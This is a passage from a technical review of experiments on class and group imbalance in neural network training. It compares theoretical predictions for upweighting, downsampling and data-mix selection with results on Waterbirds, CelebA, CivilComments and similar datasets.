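| Planes (9%) and trucks | 20 | 2 | 10.1 | 21.5 |
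| Deer (17%) and horses | 90 | 9 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Deer (17%) and horses | 20 | 9 | 4.9 | none |

For planes and trucks, the corrected weight was close to the best weight in the experiment and gave a lower worst-class error than the usual weight. The results with 20 images are noisy because each sample contains only one or two planes.

For the last row, the theory predicts that no weight will equalise the two class errors. Twenty images include about 3.4 deer on average, but the formula requires more than 4.5, which is half the effective dimension. In the experiment, the errors still differed at a weight of 60, the largest that Stromberg and colleagues tried.

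The predictions fit less well on CelebA, where the task was to detect straight hair. The best weight rose as the sample shrank, and with 20 images the corrected weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual one. But with 1,000 images, where the correction is negligible, the best weight in the experiment still differed from the predicted one. Stromberg and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shift between the validation and test images or poor generalisation. For a version of the network with 128 coordinates, they suggest that the representations are not Gaussian.

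These results depend heavily on the effective dimension. With all 512 coordinates and 20 images, a linear classifier can fit every target exactly, and the weights should then have no effect. They did have one, so either the classifier used few directions or training stopped before it fitted everything. Small changes in the dimension also matter with so few images. For a third pair of classes, cats and dogs, the paper gives the effective dimension as 3 in one place and 4 in another, and the corrected weight is 7.9 for the first value and 10.4 for the second. A stronger test would fix the rule for counting dimensions in advance, apply it to new datasets, and include group weights, since all of these tests concern class imbalance.

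### Testing the effect of group shares

If a network's representations are fixed, the optimal last layer depends on the group shares in the retraining data, not on those in the original training data. Hill and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment that traced the gains of last-layer retraining to group balance. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant.

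Retraining on a held-out set that was less balanced than the training set lowered worst-group accuracy. Retraining only the last layer at a given ratio gave a similar worst-group accuracy to training the whole network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. The correlation between the two accuracies across ratios was above 0.99 on CivilComments and averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds. It was weaker on MultiNLI and CelebA, with one value as low as 0.35, but each correlation comes from only five ratios. The same pattern appeared with a small image transformer in place of ResNet-50.

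MultiNLI was an exception to the rule that more balance is better, because its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best mix for this dataset has more of the majority groups. This can happen in the Gaussian model when the class and attribute gaps overlap, but no one measured the gaps in these experiments, so overlap is only one possible explanation.

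Pan and colleagues tested their predictions about which data to collect. They used new versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which they could generate in any proportions, and subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. They fine-tuned the whole network, which differs from the setup in the theory.

They first trained on 343 mixes of the four groups per dataset. The gradient from the Gaussian model had its largest advantage over simple balancing when nearly all the data belonged to one class, which is also where the theory places it. They then chose three starting mixes where the theory predicted a clear advantage and added data step by step. After 15 steps, worst-group accuracy was higher with the gradient in all 12 combinations of dataset and starting mix:

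| Starting mix | Waterbirds version | UrbanCars version | CelebA subset | CivilComments subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: gradient / balancing | 84.2% / 79.7% | 57.9% / 50.9% | 80.2% / 69.3% | 59.7% / 54.5% |
| 2: gradient / balancing | 73.2% / 65.8% | 40.8% / 29.9% | 64.0% / 51.8% | 32.3% / 30.1% |
| 3: gradient / balancing | 90.5% / 88.4% | 49.3% / 45.9% | 76.9% / 75.5% | 61.6% / 51.4% |

The average advantage is 6.5 points, but Pan and colleagues selected the starting mixes for their predicted divergence, so this average gives little indication of the advantage on a typical dataset. Each result averages only three runs, and the difference in group-averaged accuracy after 15 steps was statistically significant in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The consistency is still impressive, given that the theory assumes a fixed representation.

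They also compared the gradient with an empirical method on the Waterbirds version, starting from the first mix. This method enlarges each group in turn by 10% of the current dataset, retrains the network and measures which increases helped. It reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy after 15 steps, no better than balancing. Each estimate of the direction needed five training runs.

Some unbalanced mixes also did slightly better than full balance in the experiments. On the Waterbirds version, the best tenth of the mixes had average group accuracies of 95.9% to 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for full balance. Picking the best of 343 noisy results would produce some of this difference even if full balance were optimal. When Pan and colleagues retested those mixes with a different network, accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 97.3%, compared with 96.1% for full balance. This supports the claim that many mixes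 are about as good as full balance, but it's weaker evidence that any of them is better.

### Where upweighting and downsampling diverge

The theory's most general result is that upweighting and downsampling are equivalent, but this result also fails most visibly in practice. Hill and colleagues saw the same failures when they balanced groups as when they balanced classes. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell dramatically during training with upweighting and upsampling (drawing rare examples more often), but not with downsampling. Upweighting also caused a collapse on MultiNLI and a mild decline on Waterbirds.

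These collapses happened when Hill and colleagues trained every layer of the network. They argue that retraining a linear layer on fixed representations avoids this instability. So the collapses don't contradict the theorem, which compares the minimisers of two expected losses and doesn't cover how a large network behaves on a finite dataset.

Noisy gradient steps, which An and colleagues studied, can explain only part of the problem, because upsampling still collapsed even though it makes the steps less noisy. Memorisation is a more likely cause. In 20 passes through CelebA, group-balanced upsampling would show the network each photograph of a blond man about 590 times, if each pass kept its usual length. Once the network has memorised these photographs, giving them extra weight helps little, as in the theory of separable data. Downsampling shows every remaining photograph equally often.

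An experiment by Pan and colleagues fits this explanation. Their version of Waterbirds had 9,000 images, with 28 in the smallest group and 6,404 in the largest. Repeating images until all groups were the same size meant using each of the 28 about 229 times, and worst-group accuracy stayed at about 37%. With a target from the Gaussian gradient, they needed only about 31 copies of each, and worst-group accuracy was 54%.

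Downsampling to 28 images per group did far better than repeating images, although the published figures contain a mistake. They put the worst-group accuracy (83.7%) above the average over the groups (77.7%), which is impossible. The two numbers may be swapped, but either would be more than 40 points above the result for repeating images. Downsampling towards the gradient's target gave 84.8% on the worst group, but it kept 454 images instead of 112, so the extra data may account for some of the gain.

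Downsampling can also fail when it balances classes instead of groups. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds. Discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and Hill and colleagues found that this hurt worst-group accuracy. Downsampling by group did not have this problem.

On CelebA, Hill and colleagues found that downsampling still consistently beat upweighting and upsampling when they retrained only the last layer, regardless of how they had trained the rest of the network. Limited data may be the reason, because half of the validation set contains only about 91 blond men, compared with 2,048 coordinates. The theory for two classes implies that no weight can equalise the errors with so few minority examples. Downsampling treats the groups symmetrically, so it avoids this bias but adds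 noise. Regularisation probably matters too, since Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, while Welfert and colleagues used a strong one and found a difference of only 2.4 points.

### Predicting the error itself

A stricter test would use the model to predict each group's error before measuring it. Researchers would freeze a network, estimate the four group means and the shared covariance on one set of images, and put these estimates into the formulas for each intervention. They would then retrain the last layer and compare the predicted errors with the measured errors on new images. Reducing the representations to a few principal components would make the covariance easier to estimate.

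None of the studies discussed here reports this test. Welfert and colleagues give no estimated means or covariance for their real datasets. Pan and colleagues instead choose four model parameters to match four observed group accuracies, so they have no data left to check whether the model is wrong.

A single error rate determines only part of the model. If balancing gives an error of 10% and the gaps are orthogonal, then Φ(−‖Δy‖/2) = 0.10 and the class gap must be about 2.56. The error of standard training also depends on the attribute gap, which is still unknown. With a minority share of 2.5% and squared loss, the formula gives standard training a worst-group error of 15% for an attribute gap of 1, 28% for a gap of 2 and 60% for a gap of 4.

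The backgrounds in the Waterbirds retraining set are balanced, so the model can be roughly checked there without the attribute gap. The 9.9% error after balancing implies a class gap of 2.57. With 933 landbirds and 266 waterbirds, logistic regression should move the boundary towards the waterbirds by ln(933/266)/2.57 ≈ 0.49 standard deviations. This predicts a 21% error on waterbirds after standard training, but Welfert and colleagues measured a worst-group error of 14.5%. For mixup, the predicted error is between 15% and 21%, depending on how λ varies, and the measured error was 10.0%. The model predicts the direction correctly but overestimates the harm from class imbalance. This check assumes that all four groups have the same error after balancing, which published worst-group figures can't confirm.

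CelebA shows why the attribute gap has to be measured. Starting from the 19.3% error after downsampling, the same calculation predicts an error on blond men of 55% if the representations contain no information about gender and 91% if gender can be predicted perfectly from them. The measured error of 56.7% lies inside this range, but the range is so wide that almost any poor result would too.

In Pan and colleagues' model, the average group error under full balance is 1 − Φ(√m₁), where m₁ is the separability of the class, and no mix has a lower error. The best mixes in their experiments should therefore have errors close to the value this formula gives with their estimated parameters.

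| Dataset | Estimated m₁ | Predicted error | Measured error of the best mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds version | 2.142 | 7.2% | 3.5% to 4.6% |
| UrbanCars version | 0.567 | 22.6% | 15.6% to 17.4% |
| CelebA subset | 1.903 | 8.4% | 9.8% to 10.7% |
| CivilComments subset | 0.977 | 16.1% | 19.3% to 20.4% |

The predictions are roughly right, with errors of one to seven points, but they put UrbanCars and CivilComments in the wrong order. This is a demanding test, because Pan and colleagues estimated m₁ from networks trained on the standard datasets, and fine-tuning on different data changes the representations. Their advice on collecting data requires much less precision. When they changed both separabilities by up to 10% in either direction, following the gradient still generally worked better than balancing, and using only the signs of the gradient gave the same results every time.
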